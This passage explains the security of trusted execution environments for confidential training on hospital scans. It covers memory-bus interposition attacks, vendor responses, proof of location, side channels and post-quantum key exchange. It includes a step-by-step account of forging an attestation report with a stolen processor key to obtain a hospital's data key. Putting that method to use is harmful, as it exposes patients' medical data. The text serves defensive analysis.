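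Intel (2025) did not plan to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, because it had said in 2021 that its memory encryption gives only limited protection against physical attackers. Intel recommends an integrity mode on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) applies the same position to DDR5 memory and the 4th, 5th and 6th generations of its Xeon server processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no mitigations, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, apparently its response to Battering RAM, takes the same position.

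The makers' documents exclude such attacks, so the makers have not broken a promise. But many customers buy TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator, which has the machine in its own building. Chuang and colleagues regard this mismatch as the real problem. They expect the attacks to work for the foreseeable future, because Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors.

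Chuang and colleagues also extracted a private Diffie–Hellman key directly from a program inside an SGX TEE. A program that receives a hospital's data key has the same kind of private key, so an operator might obtain the data key without stealing the attestation key or forging a report.

Graphcore's chip is less exposed to this. Its working memory is inside the chip's package, and everything it exchanges with the host is encrypted with a new initialisation vector, so identical data look different once encrypted. The prototype's designers admit that the link between its controller and the chip is still open to tampering. Nvidia's H100 GPU does not encrypt its own memory, but *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the newer B100 does.

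### How one stolen key defeats checks elsewhere

A hospital normally accepts a report from any chip that the maker has certified. Suppose the developer buys a used Intel server, extracts its attestation key in the office and tells the hospitals that their job will run at a reputable cloud operator. The developer then does the following:

1. It picks a secret number `y` and computes the public share `Y = y · G`, as a genuine TEE would.
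2. It writes a report that contains `Y`, the measurement of the agreed program and whatever proof of freshness the hospital requires.
3. It signs the report with the stolen key.

Every check succeeds. The certificates lead to Intel, the signature is valid, the measurement equals the reference value and the report is new. The hospital derives a wrapping key from `Y` and sends its data key. The developer knows `y`, derives the same wrapping key and decrypts the scans on an ordinary computer, without a TEE or the program that the hospitals reviewed.

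Intel could withdraw the certificate if it learned of the theft, but a careful thief would keep the theft secret. The machine that Chuang and colleagues attacked had the status "UpToDate", so it was not missing any updates.

A forged processor report also defeats the check on a GPU. The hospitals link the two reports by having the processor sign a hash of the GPU's report. Anyone who can forge the processor's signature can insert the hash of a genuine report from any protected GPU. Chuang and colleagues did something similar with a GPU report from another computer. They passed Nvidia's attestation while running their work without any TEE, and did not have to break into the GPU. Graphcore's design involves no processor report, so a stolen Intel key would be useless against it.

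The risk grows with the number of chips a hospital accepts. If thieves have extracted a fraction p of all keys, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of n accepted keys is in the wrong hands is:

`P = 1 − (1 − p)^n`

If p is one in a million, there is a 63 per cent chance that somebody can deceive a hospital that accepts reports from any of a million chips. The chance falls to 0.0008 per cent if the hospital accepts reports only from the eight processors in its own job.

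### Proof of location and lists of approved chips

An attestation report shows which program is running but not where. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence that the machine is in a particular company's data centre, using the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records which software starts on the machine. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its own buildings, so a statement signed by one of those TPMs is evidence of location.

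The hospital has to know that both statements come from the same machine. Otherwise the developer could run the TEE in its office and forward all questions for the TPM to a rented server in the cloud. Rezabek and colleagues consider two cases:

- When the provider runs the host, each virtual machine has a software version of a TPM. Its records overlap with the measurements in Intel's report, so a mismatch exposes the fraud. The hospital still relies on the provider to set this up correctly.
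- When a customer rents the whole server and runs its own host software, the physical TPM releases the software version's signing key only if the approved host software has started. The TEE then puts a hash of the matching public key into its own report, which links the two.

The team built the system on Google's cloud with Intel TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP does not yet offer the running measurements that the method needs.

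Proof of location would expose a developer who secretly runs the job in its own office. It doesn't protect the hospitals from the cloud provider, because Rezabek and colleagues trust the provider not to tamper with its own servers. They argue that a provider would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain from such an attack. This is plausible for a large cloud company and two hospitals' scans, but it reintroduces some of the trust that the TEE was meant to remove. A bribed technician might also tamper with the servers even if the company would not.

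The security proof also assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature, so it does not cover a developer who already has a key from another machine and rents a genuine cloud server to supply the TPM's half of the evidence.

A hospital can cover that case by accepting reports only from processors on an approved list. Every Intel processor with TDX has a unique identifier, as do AMD's. Chuang and colleagues call this the more restrictive of the two approaches and report that several blockchain projects are introducing both. Intel also suggests that owners identify the platform certificates they hold, so that customers can judge how well the machines are guarded.

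If the operator compiles the list, the hospitals again have to trust the operator to be honest. They could instead send an inspector to watch the servers being installed and record the identifiers. New processors are safer than used ones, because a previous owner could have extracted a key before the chip reached the data centre. The list is short and manageable for a single training job on one server, but a public service that moves its jobs among thousands of servers would need the provider to maintain the list.

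### What timing and traffic reveal

Even if nobody breaks the encryption, the host can learn about the data by observing how a program behaves. Ohrimenko and colleagues prevented one such leak with data-oblivious algorithms, whose memory accesses do not depend on the data.

The overhead depends on the algorithm. A neural network without special shortcuts multiplies by the same weights for every scan, so there is little to hide. A decision tree follows a different path for each patient. In a full tree with 20 levels, an ordinary program reads 20 entries, and the simplest way to hide which ones is to read all of them, about a million. Ohrimenko and colleagues found more efficient methods. On large, realistic datasets, their overhead was several orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier systems based on cryptographic multi-party computation.

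Graphcore's fixed schedule prevents most leaks of this kind, and the chip's cores do not execute instructions speculatively. Vaswani and colleagues conclude that an attacker can time a whole batch but not the individual layers of the model. The operator can also measure power consumption. The paper's threat model excludes timing, power analysis and probes on the chip, but covers leaks through memory access patterns.

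Vaswani and colleagues expect the remaining signals to reveal little in typical machine learning. They argue this from the structure of the chip and did not test it by trying to recover data. The operator can at least count the encrypted frames in each hospital's stream and estimate how many scans the hospital contributed. A hospital that wants to keep this number confidential would have to add dummy records that the program ignores.

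An attacker can observe more on GPU servers, because the scans also pass through a virtual machine on an ordinary processor. Deterministic encryption can leak data there without any extra hardware if the host's software can read the encrypted memory and see which values recur. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) presents an attack of this kind on SEV-SNP, in which the attacker learns how the processor encrypts data that the attacker chose. Shen and Qin cite a 2025 attack that steals the input data of neural networks inside TEEs, which in the hospitals' case would be the scans.

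AMD's recent processors can hide the encrypted memory from the host's software and shield performance counters, which record events inside the processor and have leaked secrets in the past. The hospitals should require both features if they rent such a server. Neither feature stops an attacker who attaches a device to the memory connection. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys this way from an AMD system that was hiding its encrypted memory.

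A service with many clients can also leak information through its traffic. An operator who sees when each clinic sends requests, and how large they are, can tell which clinics are busy at night without reading any scans. Gloria Z warns that the timing and volume of traffic can even identify individual users.

### The cryptography behind the report

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (August 2026), SEV-SNP signs reports with ECDSA on the P-384 curve, hashes measurements with SHA-384 and encrypts memory with AES. The Graphcore design delivers keys through an elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman exchange and encrypts the data with 256-bit AES.

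A large enough quantum computer could break both ECDSA and elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, because they rely on the same mathematical problem and a quantum algorithm can solve it. It would weaken AES and the SHA hash functions much less. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published replacements for the two vulnerable methods, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. A signature from the middle version of ML-DSA takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 96 for ECDSA on P-384.

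The hospitals should replace the key exchange first, because the host can record everything that passes through it today. If in fifteen years it can compute a hospital's private share from the public one, it can derive the wrapping key, recover the data key from the old package and decrypt the stored scans. Forging a signature then would not expose those scans, since a hospital checks the report before the job and never relies on it again.

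On a server with a processor TEE, the parties can strengthen the key exchange in their own software. The program in the TEE creates an ML-KEM key as well as its Diffie–Hellman share and includes a hash of both public values in the attestation report. The hospital carries out both exchanges and derives the wrapping key from the two results:

`w = KDF[z_1 || z_2](public values)`

Here `z_1` is the secret from Diffie–Hellman and `z_2` the one from ML-KEM. An attacker has to break both to compute `w`. On Graphcore's chip, the controller handles the exchange, so the manufacturer would have to supply new firmware.

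The parties cannot change how the report is signed themselves. The chip's maker has to add a new signing algorithm to the chip or its firmware and certify the new keys. Code fixed in the chip may also check the maker's firmware signatures with an older algorithm, and no update can change that code.
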